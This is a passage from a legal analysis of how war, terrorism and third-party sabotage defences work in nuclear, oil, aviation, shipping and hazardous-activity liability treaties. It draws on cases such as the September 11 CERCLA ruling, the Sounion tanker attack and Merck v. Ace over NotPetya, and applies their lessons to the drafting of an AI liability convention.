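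The annex does not define terrorism. It requires operators to have taken all reasonable preventive measures if they want to rely on the natural disaster defence, but it sets no such condition for the terrorism defence. An operator that left its station's fuel depot unlocked could therefore still rely on the terrorism defence, although a court might ask whether the attack or the unlocked depot caused the spill.

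The Antarctic annex sets low limits on liability. For emergencies that do not involve a ship, the limit is 3 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), about $4 million at the 2020 exchange rate. For ships, it starts at 1 million SDRs and rises with tonnage. The annex covers only response costs, and Antarctica has no permanent population, so a broad defence mainly shifts clean-up costs between operators and governments. The same defence in an AI convention could deprive thousands of injured people of compensation.

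The annex was still not in force in 2025, twenty years after its adoption. It needs the approval of all 28 states that had a vote in Antarctic decisions when they adopted it.

### Aircraft and passenger ships: liable up to a limit

After September 11, governments negotiated the 2009 Montreal convention on unlawful interference with aircraft, which covers damage that hijacked or sabotaged aircraft do to people and property on the ground. It makes the airline strictly liable even though the airline is a victim of the same crime. In return, it caps the airline's liability according to the aircraft's weight, from 750,000 SDRs for the lightest to 700 million SDRs (about $960 million) for the heaviest.

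Above the cap, an international fund would pay up to a further 3 billion SDRs (about $4.1 billion) for each event. Charges on passengers and freight would supply the money. Victims could not sue manufacturers or airports, but they could sue anyone who committed, organised or financed the attack. If the damage exceeded the fund's limit, they could claim the rest from the airline by proving that it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

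The convention also avoids having to define terrorism. It defines "unlawful interference" as an offence under the existing treaties against hijacking and aircraft sabotage, so a court would consider what the attacker did to the aircraft and could ignore the motive. An AI convention could do the same by listing acts, such as intrusion into a hospital's network or the release of a pathogen, and setting a liability limit for them.

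Few states have joined the Montreal convention, and it is not in force. To enter into force, it needs 35 ratifications by states whose airports together handle at least 750 million departing passengers a year. Its details are useful as a design, but its fund is untested.

A similar arrangement has been in force for passenger ships since April 2014. The 2002 version of the Athens Convention makes a carrier strictly liable for deaths and injuries in a shipping incident up to 250,000 SDRs per passenger. Between that sum and 400,000 SDRs, the carrier is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. The carrier is not strictly liable if war caused the incident, or if a third party intended the incident and was its sole cause.

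That leaves the carrier liable for terrorism when its own failings contributed, for example when its staff let a passenger carry a bomb past a broken scanner. Insurers were unwilling to cover this risk without a limit. In 2006 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, therefore drew up a reservation that states could attach when they joined. The reservation limits the carrier's liability for war and terrorism to 250,000 SDRs per passenger or 340 million SDRs per ship, whichever is lower.

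The ceiling for the whole ship reduces payments once more than 1,360 people claim the full amount. If 5,000 people died on a large cruise ship, each family would receive on average 68,000 SDRs, about $93,000. Without the reservation, each could claim up to 400,000 SDRs under the convention. The IMO guidelines also let insurers exclude losses from cyber-attacks, so copying them into an AI treaty would leave a serious gap.

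| Treaty | Is the operator liable for terrorism? | Amount | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, as revised in 2004 | Yes, whatever the scale | At least €700 million | Yes |
| Vienna, as amended in 1997 | Yes, unless the attack amounts to armed conflict | At least 300 million SDRs, half of which the state may provide | Yes |
| Antarctic Annex VI | No | 3 million SDRs, or a limit based on tonnage for ships | No |
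| Montreal, 2009 | Yes | Up to 700 million SDRs from the airline and 3 billion from a fund | No |
| Athens, 2002, with the IMO reservation | Yes, unless the attackers were the whole cause | 250,000 SDRs per passenger and 340 million per ship | Yes |

### The September 11 ruling

No court has decided whether a terrorist attack triggers the war clause in one of these treaties. The closest decision comes from the United States, under CERCLA, a 1980 pollution statute. CERCLA makes owners and operators pay to clean up hazardous substances whether or not they were at fault. A defendant is not liable if it proves that the release was caused "solely by" an act of war, so the statute resembles a liability convention in both its general rule and its exception.

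When the World Trade Center collapsed, toxic dust spread across Lower Manhattan. Klasfeld, in *WTC Owners Dodge Bill for September 11 ‘Act of War’*, lists asbestos, benzene, lead and mercury among its contents. Some of the dust settled in a twelve-storey office building one block south of the towers. In 2008 the building's developer, Cedar & Washington Associates, sued to recover the cost of the clean-up. The defendants included the owner and leaseholders of the World Trade Center and the airlines whose planes the hijackers had flown into it.

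The trial judge first dismissed the case on other grounds, but the Second Circuit appeals court sent it back for a ruling on the war defence. Hellerstein (2013), in *In re September 11 Litigation*, then held that the defence applied. The appeals court upheld that decision in May 2014.

Judge Dennis Jacobs, who wrote the appeal opinion, reasoned that the attacks "wrested from the defendants all control over the planes and the buildings" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Court Exempts Airlines from Developer’s Sept. 11 Environmental Claim*, 2014). CERCLA was meant to make those responsible for pollution pay, and the court saw little sense in charging victims of the hijacking. The court also did not require a formal declaration of war. The ABA Journal reports that it relied on the federal government's own treatment of the attacks as an act of war.

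The court left open whether any other terrorist attack could be an act of war under CERCLA. It also warned that the phrase might mean something else in an insurance policy or in the federal Anti-Terrorism Act, which separates war from terrorism. According to the Gibbons Law Alert, this was the first case in which the CERCLA war defence succeeded. In the only earlier reported case, another appeals court refused to apply it to companies that made fuel under government contracts during the Second World War.

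The warning about insurance helped the court reconcile its decision with its own precedent. In the Pan American hijacking case forty years earlier, it had held that war requires a government on each side, or at least a body with significant attributes of one, and that the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine did not qualify. Al-Qaeda was not a government either, but the 1974 ruling rested partly on a narrow reading of insurers' exclusions.

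The 2014 ruling is weakest in its treatment of the word "solely". The law professor Turley (2014) objects that airlines had for years refused basic security changes such as reinforced cockpit doors. If stronger doors would have kept the hijackers out, the airlines' refusal helped to cause the release. Jacobs's answer was that CERCLA did not oblige the defendants "to anticipate or prevent" such acts. That is a plausible reading of a pollution statute, but it would be a poor guide to a treaty meant to make the operator pay regardless of what it should have anticipated. The Paris commentary's principle that precautions are the operator's job supports the opposite approach.

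Relying on the government's view would also cause problems in a treaty with many members. A president may call an attack "war" to rally voters or justify a military response, with little thought for compensation. If that label settled the matter, one government could block claims by victims abroad through its choice of words. The problem would be worse if the operator were a state company, because the government that labelled the attack would also own the defendant.

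### The same attack under each treaty

The US commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that the plotters' leader, Mohamed Atta, had considered striking a nuclear facility seen on practice flights near New York. If a hijacked airliner had caused a radioactive release there, the Price-Anderson Act would have governed the claims, and its war exclusion uses the same phrase as CERCLA's. The operator could cite the 2014 decision to argue that the exclusion applies, but the decision does not settle the point, because the court tied its ruling to CERCLA's purpose.

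If the same aircraft had hit a French reactor, the operator would have had to pay under the revised Paris Convention. The "whatever its scale" sentence describes this case almost exactly.

Under the **Vienna Convention**, the operator could argue that the attack was part of an armed conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, and the United States had fired missiles at its camps. But these attacks were months or years apart, and the Yugoslav tribunal's test requires protracted violence when only one side is a state. The war in Afghanistan began only in October 2001, and it would be odd if a military response could retroactively cancel the claims of people injured in the attack that provoked it. The operator would probably lose, though a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

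The Montreal convention would have applied to the September 11 attacks only if the United States had joined and opted to include domestic flights, because all four hijacked planes were on domestic routes. Each Boeing 767 that struck the towers falls in the weight class with a limit of 300 million SDRs. Even if a court had treated the crashes as two events, doubling the money available from the fund, the total would have been about 6.6 billion SDRs, or $9 billion. Insured losses from the attacks exceeded $30 billion, although not all of these were losses on the ground that the convention would cover.

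After a terrorist attack, an operator under the Antarctic annex would owe nothing. A tanker owner under the oil pollution convention would probably owe nothing either, since the defence for deliberate acts by third parties would normally be enough without the war clause. Liability to the victims therefore depends much more on the treaty's wording than on any general legal view of terrorism. An AI convention that excused "acts of war" without defining them would leave the first court that heard a case to decide whether they included terrorism.

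### Armed groups that govern territory

In 2001, al-Qaeda was a network sheltering in a country it did not govern. Some groups that governments list as terrorist also run cities, collect taxes and field armies, which makes it much harder to classify their attacks as terrorism or war. The Houthis, who have held Yemen's capital since 2014, are the best current example.

On 21 August 2024 Houthi forces attacked the *Sounion*, a Greek-flagged tanker, in the Red Sea. It was carrying about 150,000 tonnes of crude oil, roughly four times what the *Exxon Valdez* spilled off Alaska in 1989. A French warship evacuated the crew the next day. Houthi fighters then boarded the abandoned ship, set off explosives on its deck and released a video of the blasts. Fires burned for weeks, but the cargo tanks largely held, and salvors towed the ship away without a major spill.

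If the oil had reached the coast of a country that applies the 1992 oil pollution convention, the shipowner could have tried to rely on several of the terms in the war clause.

**Insurrection** describes the Houthis' fight within Yemen better than it describes their attack on the *Sounion*. They have fought to replace Yemen's recognised government, which satisfies the purpose test in the Pan American case. But they said they had targeted the *Sounion* because its owner's ships had called at Israeli ports, and burning a Greek tanker did not help them take power in Yemen. The same objection applies to **civil war**, because neither the ship nor its owner belonged to a side in the Yemeni conflict.

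The **hostilities** defence is much stronger. The Houthis are clearly large and organised enough to meet the English test in *Atlantic Mutual v. King*. By August 2024 they had exchanged fire with American, British and Israeli forces, and attacks on shipping were a central part of that fighting. A court would probably accept the defence even though the United States lists the Houthis as terrorists. The listing serves sanctions law and does not determine whether a group is taking part in hostilities.

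The owner would have had a second defence, because the Houthis caused the damage on purpose. Victims would still have been affected by whether a court called the attack terrorism or hostilities. An international fund pays people whom the shipowner does not compensate, and it has an exception for war and hostilities but none for deliberate damage by third parties. The fund would have had to pay if a court called the attack terrorism outside any hostilities, but victims might have received nothing from the owner or the fund if the court called it an act of hostilities.

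An attack on a nuclear plant can also be called both terrorism and war. In December 2017 the Houthis claimed to have fired a missile at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, then under construction. The Emirates denied it. They were fighting the Houthis in Yemen at the time and were a party to the amended Vienna Convention. If a missile had caused a radioactive release from a working reactor, the convention would almost certainly have excused the operator from liability to the victims, even if the attackers were called terrorists, because the attack would have been an ordinary act in an existing armed conflict.

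The hardest case is a covert attack on civilians by a group of this kind. In November 2015 Islamic State, which then governed much of Syria and Iraq, killed 130 people in and around Paris. France had been bombing the group for more than a year, and President François Hollande called the killings an act of war. If the attackers had entered a French reactor instead, the operator could have argued that France and Islamic State were already in an armed conflict and that the raid was an act of that conflict.

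A court that applies the Paris Convention today should still make the operator pay. France and Belgium were among the states that adopted the "whatever its scale" sentence a year after those killings, and they can hardly have meant it to cover only minor incidents. The operator would have a better chance of avoiding liability under the Vienna Convention, since the expert group left that possibility open.

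This part of the Vienna rule would suit AI badly. Suppose members of Islamic State, which lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019, had used a company's model to shut down a city's water supply in 2015 and did the same today. The developer might escape liability for the first attack, because the group was then fighting a war, but have to pay for the second, even though its safeguards and the harm were the same.

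## Damage caused on purpose by a third party

If an attack does not count as an act of war, the operator may still escape liability under a third-party intent clause, which can cover a lone vandal as well as an army. The oil pollution treaties allow this defence if the shipowner can show that the third party was the sole cause of the damage. A Council of Europe treaty on dangerous activities allows it only if the operator had appropriate safety measures in place. The nuclear treaties do not include it, and they keep operators liable even for damage from stolen fuel.

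### The defence in the oil treaties

Under Article III of the 1969 oil pollution convention (as reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide), a shipowner is not liable if it proves that a third party "wholly caused" the damage by an act or omission "done with intent to cause damage". The same wording appears in the 1992 version, in the 2001 Bunkers Convention, which covers ships' own fuel, and in the HNS Convention, which covers hazardous cargoes such as chemicals and liquefied gas and had not entered into force by 2025. The 1999 Basel Protocol on hazardous waste, also not in force, has a similar defence for a third party's "wrongful intentional conduct".

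If this defence succeeds, the victim cannot sue the owner for negligence instead, because the oil convention allows claims against the owner only under the convention's rules. The victim can sue the attacker, or claim from a compensation fund if one covers the loss.

Courts have rarely had to apply the clause, so its meaning depends mostly on the text and on decisions about similar words.

### "Wholly caused"

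If "wholly" were read literally, the defence could never succeed, because the oil on the owner's ship is always part of the cause. The word must mean that no fault or defect on the owner's side helped to cause the damage. The drafters wrote "wholly or partially" for victims' own fault but only "wholly" for this defence, so a saboteur who was only part of the cause does not excuse the owner.

The remaining question is whether an unlocked valve is part of the cause. Judges have answered it differently in other areas of law. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on the fourth floor of a Melbourne building and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock below. The Privy Council held that the landlord was not liable for a stranger's malicious act. In *Mediterranean Freight Services Ltd v BP Oil International Ltd (The Fiona)* (1994), which concerned an explosion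 on a tanker, the English Court of Appeal similarly remarked that if an arsonist ignites gas from a dangerous cargo, people would ordinarily say that the cargo only gave the arsonist an opportunity to cause the damage.

The House of Lords took the opposite view in *Empress Car v. National Rivers Authority* (1998). A company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. The tank stood inside a protective wall, but the company had run a pipe to a drum outside the wall, and the tap had no lock. One night in March 1995 an unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel reached the river. The judges upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that vandalism is an ordinary fact of life that a company with a diesel tank has to expect, though a terrorist attack would be different. Hoffmann also pointed out that what counts as a cause depends on the purpose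 of the legal rule. There is good reason to count the missing lock as a cause under a statute meant to make companies prevent pollution.

A liability convention has much the same reason, and the word "wholly" helps victims further. The owner must prove that the vandal was the entire cause, so victims do not have to show that the lock mattered more than the vandal. The defence should therefore fail whenever a proper lock would have prevented or reduced the damage. If the attackers had explosives that would have opened any lock, the weak lock contributed nothing and the defence still applies.

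The closest decisions on the convention itself concern a related defence, for damage "wholly caused" by an authority's negligence in maintaining lights and other navigational aids. In October 1977 the Soviet tanker *Tsesis* struck a rock in the Stockholm archipelago that Swedish officials knew about but had left off the chart. Sweden's Supreme Court excused the owner in 1983. The owner of the *José Marti*, another Soviet tanker, raised the same defence after the ship ran aground south of Stockholm in 1981 and lost. An owner can evidently prove that another party "wholly caused" the damage, at least where that party's fault is as clear as leaving a known rock off a chart.

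### "Intent to cause damage"

A third party's negligence gives the owner no defence. In December 2007 a crane barge broke loose in rough weather off South Korea and holed the anchored tanker *Hebei Spirit*. About 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. Nobody had meant to cause a spill, so the tanker's owner had to compensate the victims up to its liability cap.

A third party's recklessness is probably not enough for the defence either. Under the 1992 text, an owner loses its liability cap if it meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result. The third-party clause mentions only intent, which suggests that the drafters left recklessness out on purpose. This is not conclusive, because they carried the clause over from the 1969 text, where the rule on the cap did not mention recklessness. Still, if a speedboat driver cuts across a tanker's bow for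 a dare and causes a collision, the tanker's owner would probably still be liable.

The defence is harder to apply when a criminal acts deliberately but for some purpose other than causing damage. In August 2007 unknown smugglers used the ship *B Atlantic* in an attempt to get drugs out of Venezuela, and the authorities detained it for so long that the owners claimed for a total loss. Their war risks policy covered malicious damage. Lord Mance, giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in 2018, decided for the insurers because the smugglers had hoped to go unnoticed and bore the ship no ill will. Thieves who drill into a tank to steal oil similarly have no wish to cause a spill, so the owner would probably remain liable under the oil convention. The defence could succeed under the Basel Protocol, which requires only that the thieves' conduct be intentional and wrongful.

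The oil clause also refers to "damage", although the convention separately defines "pollution damage". Someone who fixes a mine to a hull to sink the ship, without considering the coastline, intends damage in the ordinary sense, which probably satisfies the clause's intent requirement.

Owners may have more trouble with proof than with any of these definitions. The owner has to show that the third party meant to cause the damage, though the police may never find that person. If the evidence fits a careless trespasser as well as a saboteur, the defence fails.

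### Who counts as a third party

The oil convention does not define "third party", but its other provisions show that an employee should not count. The 1969 text forbids any claim against the owner's servants or agents, under the convention or otherwise. If a deckhand who opened a valve out of spite were a third party, the owner would have a defence and the deckhand would have immunity, so the victims could recover from neither. The 1992 version weakens this argument by removing the immunity of employees who meant to cause the damage, although few deckhands could pay for an oil spill.

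An owner might reply that an employee who pursues a private grudge is no longer acting for the employer. The UK Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2020, when it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. But that case concerned an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. The shipowner, which chose the crew, is liable in its own right for oil from its ship.

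The insurer may refuse to pay victims if the damage came from the wilful misconduct of the owner "himself", but a deckhand's misconduct does not give it this defence.

Contractors are harder to classify as third parties. A guard from an outside security firm is not the owner's employee, but the owner gave the guard access. CERCLA, the American pollution statute, excludes from its third-party defence acts by employees, agents and anyone whose act occurred in connection with a contract with the defendant. It also requires the defendant to have taken precautions against foreseeable acts by outsiders. An AI convention would need similar detail, because developers give cloud providers, data contractors and business customers access to their systems.

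### Defences that depend on precautions

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (1993), usually called the Lugano Convention, covers professional work with dangerous chemicals, genetically modified organisms, pathogens and waste. An operator is not liable if it proves that a third party caused the damage on purpose "despite safety measures appropriate to the type of dangerous activity in question".

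The required security depends on the activity, so a laboratory that stores anthrax needs better security than a paint warehouse. A small firm cannot plead that guards are expensive. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes the defence as covering acts outside the operator's control, so it would rarely cover an act by an employee on shift. According to the report, neither holding a permit nor complying with it is in itself a ground for exemption, so an operator could meet every licence condition and still lose because its security was inadequate.

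This condition brings back some of the argument about fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid. The court has to decide how many guards or cameras were appropriate, and both sides will call experts. But the operator carries the burden of proof, and victims can ask the court to make the operator disclose details of its equipment. The operator may refuse to disclose anything that would incriminate it, but if it withholds its security records, it will struggle to prove that its security was appropriate.

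The Lugano war defence has no such condition, so an operator with poor fences would have a reason to describe sabotage as an act of hostilities.

A successful defence does less harm to victims under Lugano than under the oil convention. The Council of Europe explains that Lugano is not exclusive, so victims can still bring a negligence claim under national law. None of this has been tested, because Lugano is not in force.

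The European Union's 2004 Environmental Liability Directive, which is in force, applies a similar test. An operator need not bear the cost of preventing or repairing environmental damage if it proves that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures. The third party need not have intended the damage, so the defence can also cover an accident caused by a careless lorry driver. The directive concerns harm to protected species, water and land, and it gives injured people no right to compensation. When the defence succeeds, the cost falls mainly on public authorities, which may try to recover it from the third party.

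### Nuclear operators can sue the saboteur

Nuclear operators are liable even when a third party causes the damage on purpose. They can only seek to recover the money from the saboteur, and the 2004 protocol to the Paris Convention narrowed that right. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1960), as amended in 1982, required only that the individual intended to cause damage. The current text requires intent to cause *nuclear* damage. Whoever drained the oil from the turbine at the Doel 4 reactor may have intended only to damage the turbine. If radiation had escaped, the operator could have sued that person under the old wording but might have failed under the new.

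The rule that the operator has recourse only against the individual, not the employer, matters most for contractors. If a maintenance firm's technician sabotages a reactor, the operator can sue the firm only if their contract expressly allows it. A careful operator would negotiate such a clause before letting the firm's staff on site, although the firm might refuse or charge heavily for the risk. The oil and Lugano conventions do not restrict recourse in this way. A shipowner who had to pay because of an inadequate lock can pursue the attackers and, if national law allows, the organisation that sent them.

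Channelling also restricts the victims' own right to sue. Under the Paris Convention, nobody else is liable for the nuclear damage while the operator is liable, not even a saboteur. Victims whose losses exceed the operator's cap therefore cannot sue the person who caused the release, even if that person could pay. They can sue an intentional wrongdoer only when the operator is not liable, for example because of the war clause. The *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963), the Vienna treaty, has the same structure. The drafters wanted to protect suppliers from lawsuits, but there is no obvious reason to protect saboteurs. An AI convention could channel claims to the developer and still let victims sue anyone who harmed them on purpose.

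### Stolen nuclear material

If a thief takes spent fuel from a storage pond and releases it years later in another city, the pond's operator is still liable. Under the Paris Convention, if material is outside any nuclear installation when it causes damage, the operator of the last installation that held it is liable, unless another operator has since taken charge of it or accepted liability in writing. A thief is not an operator, so theft does not transfer liability. The Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary confirms that this rule covers material that was stolen, lost, jettisoned or abandoned. The result is the same under the Vienna Convention, because the operator remains responsible for material from its plant until another operator takes over.

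Victims have to show where the material came from, but not that the plant was badly guarded. Proving the source may require a laboratory to match the material's composition to a particular reactor's fuel.

The older treaties put a time limit on this liability. Under the 1963 Vienna text, claims expire ten years after the incident, and no later than twenty years after the theft. If a thief stole fuel in 2000 and dispersed it in 2012, victims would have until 2020 to sue, two years earlier than the ordinary limit. If the thief dispersed it in 2021 instead, the time limit would have passed before anyone was hurt.

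The 1982 Paris text had the same twenty-year cut-off for unrecovered material, but the current text has no separate rule for stolen material. The usual limits of thirty and ten years run from the incident, however old the theft. The 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention also allows thirty years for death and injury (*Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions*, 2006). If a thief took plutonium in 2030 and released it in 2080, people who developed cancer as a result could sue until 2110. Insurers dislike such long exposure because, as the Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges, they would have to hold reserves for decades against expired policies. Stolen model weights would pose the same problem for AI developers' insurers.

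The Lugano Convention has no equivalent rule, although it covers pathogens. It makes operators liable for incidents that happen while they control the activity. If a thief stole a pathogen from a laboratory and released it a year later, the laboratory would argue that it had lost control long before. Victims could answer that the theft and the release were a series of occurrences with the same origin, because the convention then makes anyone who was the operator during any of those occurrences liable. If they won that point, the laboratory could still use the third-party defence by showing that its security was appropriate.

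### One act of sabotage under each rule

Suppose a site beside a river stores tanks of hazardous liquid. Its intruder alarm has been off for a month, and the manager knows. One night a stranger with a grudge climbs the fence and opens a drain valve. The liquid runs into the river for six hours, until the day shift arrives, and does €50 million of damage. If the alarm had been on, a guard would have closed the valve within ten minutes and the damage would have been €1 million. Each treaty covers a different kind of site, but we can apply each treaty's rule to these facts if we ignore liability caps.

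Under the **oil rule**, the operator has to prove that the stranger wholly caused the damage. It cannot do so for at least €49 million of the damage, because that part would not have happened if the alarm had worked. It could argue that the stranger alone caused the first €1 million, but the convention does not make clear whether a court may divide the damage.

Under the Lugano rule, the operator would probably owe the full €50 million, because a working alarm is surely an appropriate measure for such a site and the operator did not have one. Under the EU directive, the authorities could charge the operator for restoring the river, but a farmer whose cattle died would need a claim under national law.

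Under the nuclear rule, the operator owes €50 million and the alarm is irrelevant. The operator may sue the stranger only if the stranger meant to cause nuclear damage.

The oil and Lugano rules differ more if the stranger blows the tank open and it empties before any guard could have arrived, so that a working alarm would have made no difference. The operator then has a complete defence under the oil rule, because nothing it did or failed to do contributed to the damage. Under Lugano the operator should probably pay, although it would argue that a cure for the missing precaution would not have helped. Damage can hardly happen "despite" measures that were not in place, and the Council of Europe says the purpose of strict liability is to encourage operators to take all useful preventive measures.

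| Rule | Alarm off, and it would have cut the spill short | Alarm off, but it would have made no difference | Alarm and other security in order | Stranger steals a drum and empties it elsewhere two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Pays at least €49 million | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Outside the treaty |
| Lugano | Probably pays in full | Probably pays in full | Pays nothing | Disputed; has a defence if security was appropriate |
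| Nuclear | Pays in full | Pays in full | Pays in full | Pays in full |

The theft falls outside the oil convention because that treaty covers only oil that escapes from the ship. If the stranger pumped oil into a lorry and dumped it in a lake, the shipowner would need no defence under the treaty. A nuclear operator would owe compensation for damage caused by the stolen drum even if its alarm had worked and the thief had overpowered every guard.

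## State cyber operations and military use of AI

A government can use an AI system to do damage, for example by breaking into a power company, or it can attack the computers that an AI system runs on. In either case, the operator's first defence would be the war clause. No court has applied the war clause of a liability convention to a cyber-attack, but American insurers have tried to use a similar clause to avoid paying for losses from one.

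### NotPetya and the Merck case

In 2017 attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses used to send tax data to the government, and hid a back door in the program's updates. On 27 June they released NotPetya, malware that encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft. The American drug company Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 Merck computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, as the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division recounted in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck put its losses above $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

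Merck's "all risks" property insurance provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible and expressly covered corrupted data. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still refusing to pay, with $699,475,000 in dispute. They relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

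The insurers argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will. In May 2023 the court rejected this and held that the exclusion requires military action. An attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers did not qualify, whoever had launched it, so the judges did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. They also declined to define which cyber-attacks the exclusion would cover. The insurers appealed to the state's Supreme Court but settled with Merck in January 2024, before that court ruled.

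The court relied partly on older cases about physical damage. In one, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation, and an American court held in 1922 that this was not a war loss. In another, a parachute flare dropped from an aircraft near Saigon during the Vietnam War drifted onto a milk-processing plant and burned it down. The exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation, even though nobody was aiming at the plant.

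The flare case may be closer to Merck's than the judges acknowledged. They described NotPetya as wholly outside any armed conflict, but Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and linked it to that conflict. If the White House was right, Merck resembled the milk plant, a bystander that the fighting happened to reach. The court's decision is still defensible, because wiping the computers of firms that file Ukrainian taxes is hard to describe as a military operation. But a court that heard full evidence about Russia's aims could have decided otherwise.

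A judge interpreting a treaty could use the *Merck* ruling only as an analogy. New Jersey courts, like the court in the Pan American hijacking case, read insurers' exclusions narrowly. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court instead gives the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The *Merck* trial judge also criticised the insurers for not updating their wording as cyber-attacks became more common. That is a fair criticism of a company that renews its policies every year, but it would be unfair to apply it to states that need decades to amend a treaty.

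The ruling's result still carries over fairly well to a treaty war clause. The insurance exclusion was broader, since it covered any "hostile" action, even in peacetime. If those words did not cover NotPetya, "armed conflict" and "hostilities" are unlikely to. Several professors of international law also told the court that "war" and "hostilities" mean the use of armed force between rival states, and that the US government had been careful not to stretch them to cover malicious cyber activity. This argument does not depend on insurance law, so a court applying the treaty could adopt it directly.

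### The Lloyd's clauses

Insurers responded by rewriting their exclusions. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, published four model clauses, ranging from one that excluded all cover for state cyber operations to much narrower versions. It revised them in January 2023. Lloyd's itself told its underwriters in August 2022 to address state-backed attacks in their cyber policies, because one such attack could hit thousands of policyholders at once. From July 2024 it banned new policies with non-compliant wording (Turk 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings*).

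The strictest clause is the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023). The most generous is No. 4, first issued as *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021) and revised as *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023). No. 4 excludes peacetime cyber operations only if they do major harm to a state's defence or security, or to its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity.

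| Clause | Ordinary peacetime operation | Operation that cripples an essential service | Operation that is part of a war | Evidence of who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (2023) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Any that is objectively reasonable |
| No. 4 (2021) | Covered | Excluded, but computers in other countries stay covered unless major powers are exchanging attacks | Excluded | Mainly the view of the government where the affected computers are |
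| No. 4 (2023) | Covered | Excluded, but computers in other countries stay covered | Excluded, as are operations in immediate preparation for war | Any that is objectively reasonable |

Under No. 1, Merck would have lost if the insurers had proved that Russia was responsible. Under the 2023 version of No. 4, the result is less certain. NotPetya probably did enough harm to Ukraine's banks and public services to meet the threshold for exclusion, but most of Merck's computers were outside Ukraine and would have stayed covered unless the operation was part of a war. The case would therefore have depended on whether NotPetya was part of the fighting in Ukraine, which the judges did not decide and the new wording does not settle.

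These clauses exclude the policyholder's liability to other people as well as its own losses. Suppose a foreign state used an AI developer's model to cause a blackout in peacetime, and a convention held the developer liable because the war clause did not apply. The developer's cyber insurer could still refuse to pay. A convention that requires insurance would therefore need to bar insurers from using exclusions wider than its own war clause.

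Lloyd's also permits a type of clause that applies outside war only if a state has responded with force and the damage to infrastructure is broad. Treaty drafters should avoid this test, because a victim's compensation would depend on whether a government chose to retaliate.

### Proving who did it

To use the war clause, the operator must connect the attack to a state or an organised armed group and then show that it was an act of armed conflict. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, such as a military intelligence service, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Paying and encouraging them is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but, without effective control of the operations in question, was not responsible for their abuses.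 The Yugoslav tribunal later accepted an easier test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. Hackers whom a government merely tolerates would fail both tests. According to the Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023), one of the 2023 Lloyd's clauses also seems to leave out such "patriotic" hackers.

English and American civil courts ask whether an alleged fact is more likely than not to be true. Many continental European judges must be firmly convinced of it, so the same evidence could be sufficient in one country but not in another. Intelligence agencies rate their confidence in their findings as low, moderate or high, and these ratings match neither standard.

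Governments may also disagree about who carried out an attack. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya, but Russia denied responsibility. In October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of using 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against its national time centre. Fortune (2025) reports that the Chinese ministry that made the accusation said it had evidence but did not include it in its public post. A court could hardly treat such an accusation as proof, even though it may be true.

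In disputes over attribution, the original Lloyd's clause gave most weight to the findings of the government of the country where the affected computers were. Until that government decided, the insurer could withhold payment based on a reasonable inference about who was responsible. If the government took too long or said nothing, the insurer had to prove its case with other evidence. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) has similar rules. According to the Insurance Journal, attribution was the most controversial part of the original clauses, and the revised ones treat an official finding as one possible piece of evidence. Some revised clauses omit the attribution paragraph, as Jenner & Block note in *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*.

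The 2021 rule would work badly in a treaty. The White House took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and victims cannot wait that long for money to pay medical bills. If malware reaches 64 countries, each government could also reach its own conclusion about who was responsible, or none might give one.

Secret evidence is a separate problem, because governments often withhold it to protect an informant or a wiretap. English judges can hear such evidence without showing it to the other side, whose interests a security-cleared lawyer represents. The US government can keep state secrets out of a case completely. If the convention puts the burden of proof on the operator, the operator loses when the evidence never reaches the court. That is hard on an operator that was the victim of a foreign army, but the people injured have even less access to intelligence files.

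AI is making cyber operations harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat a highly skilled operation as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because one person with AI tools can now run campaigns that once required a skilled team.

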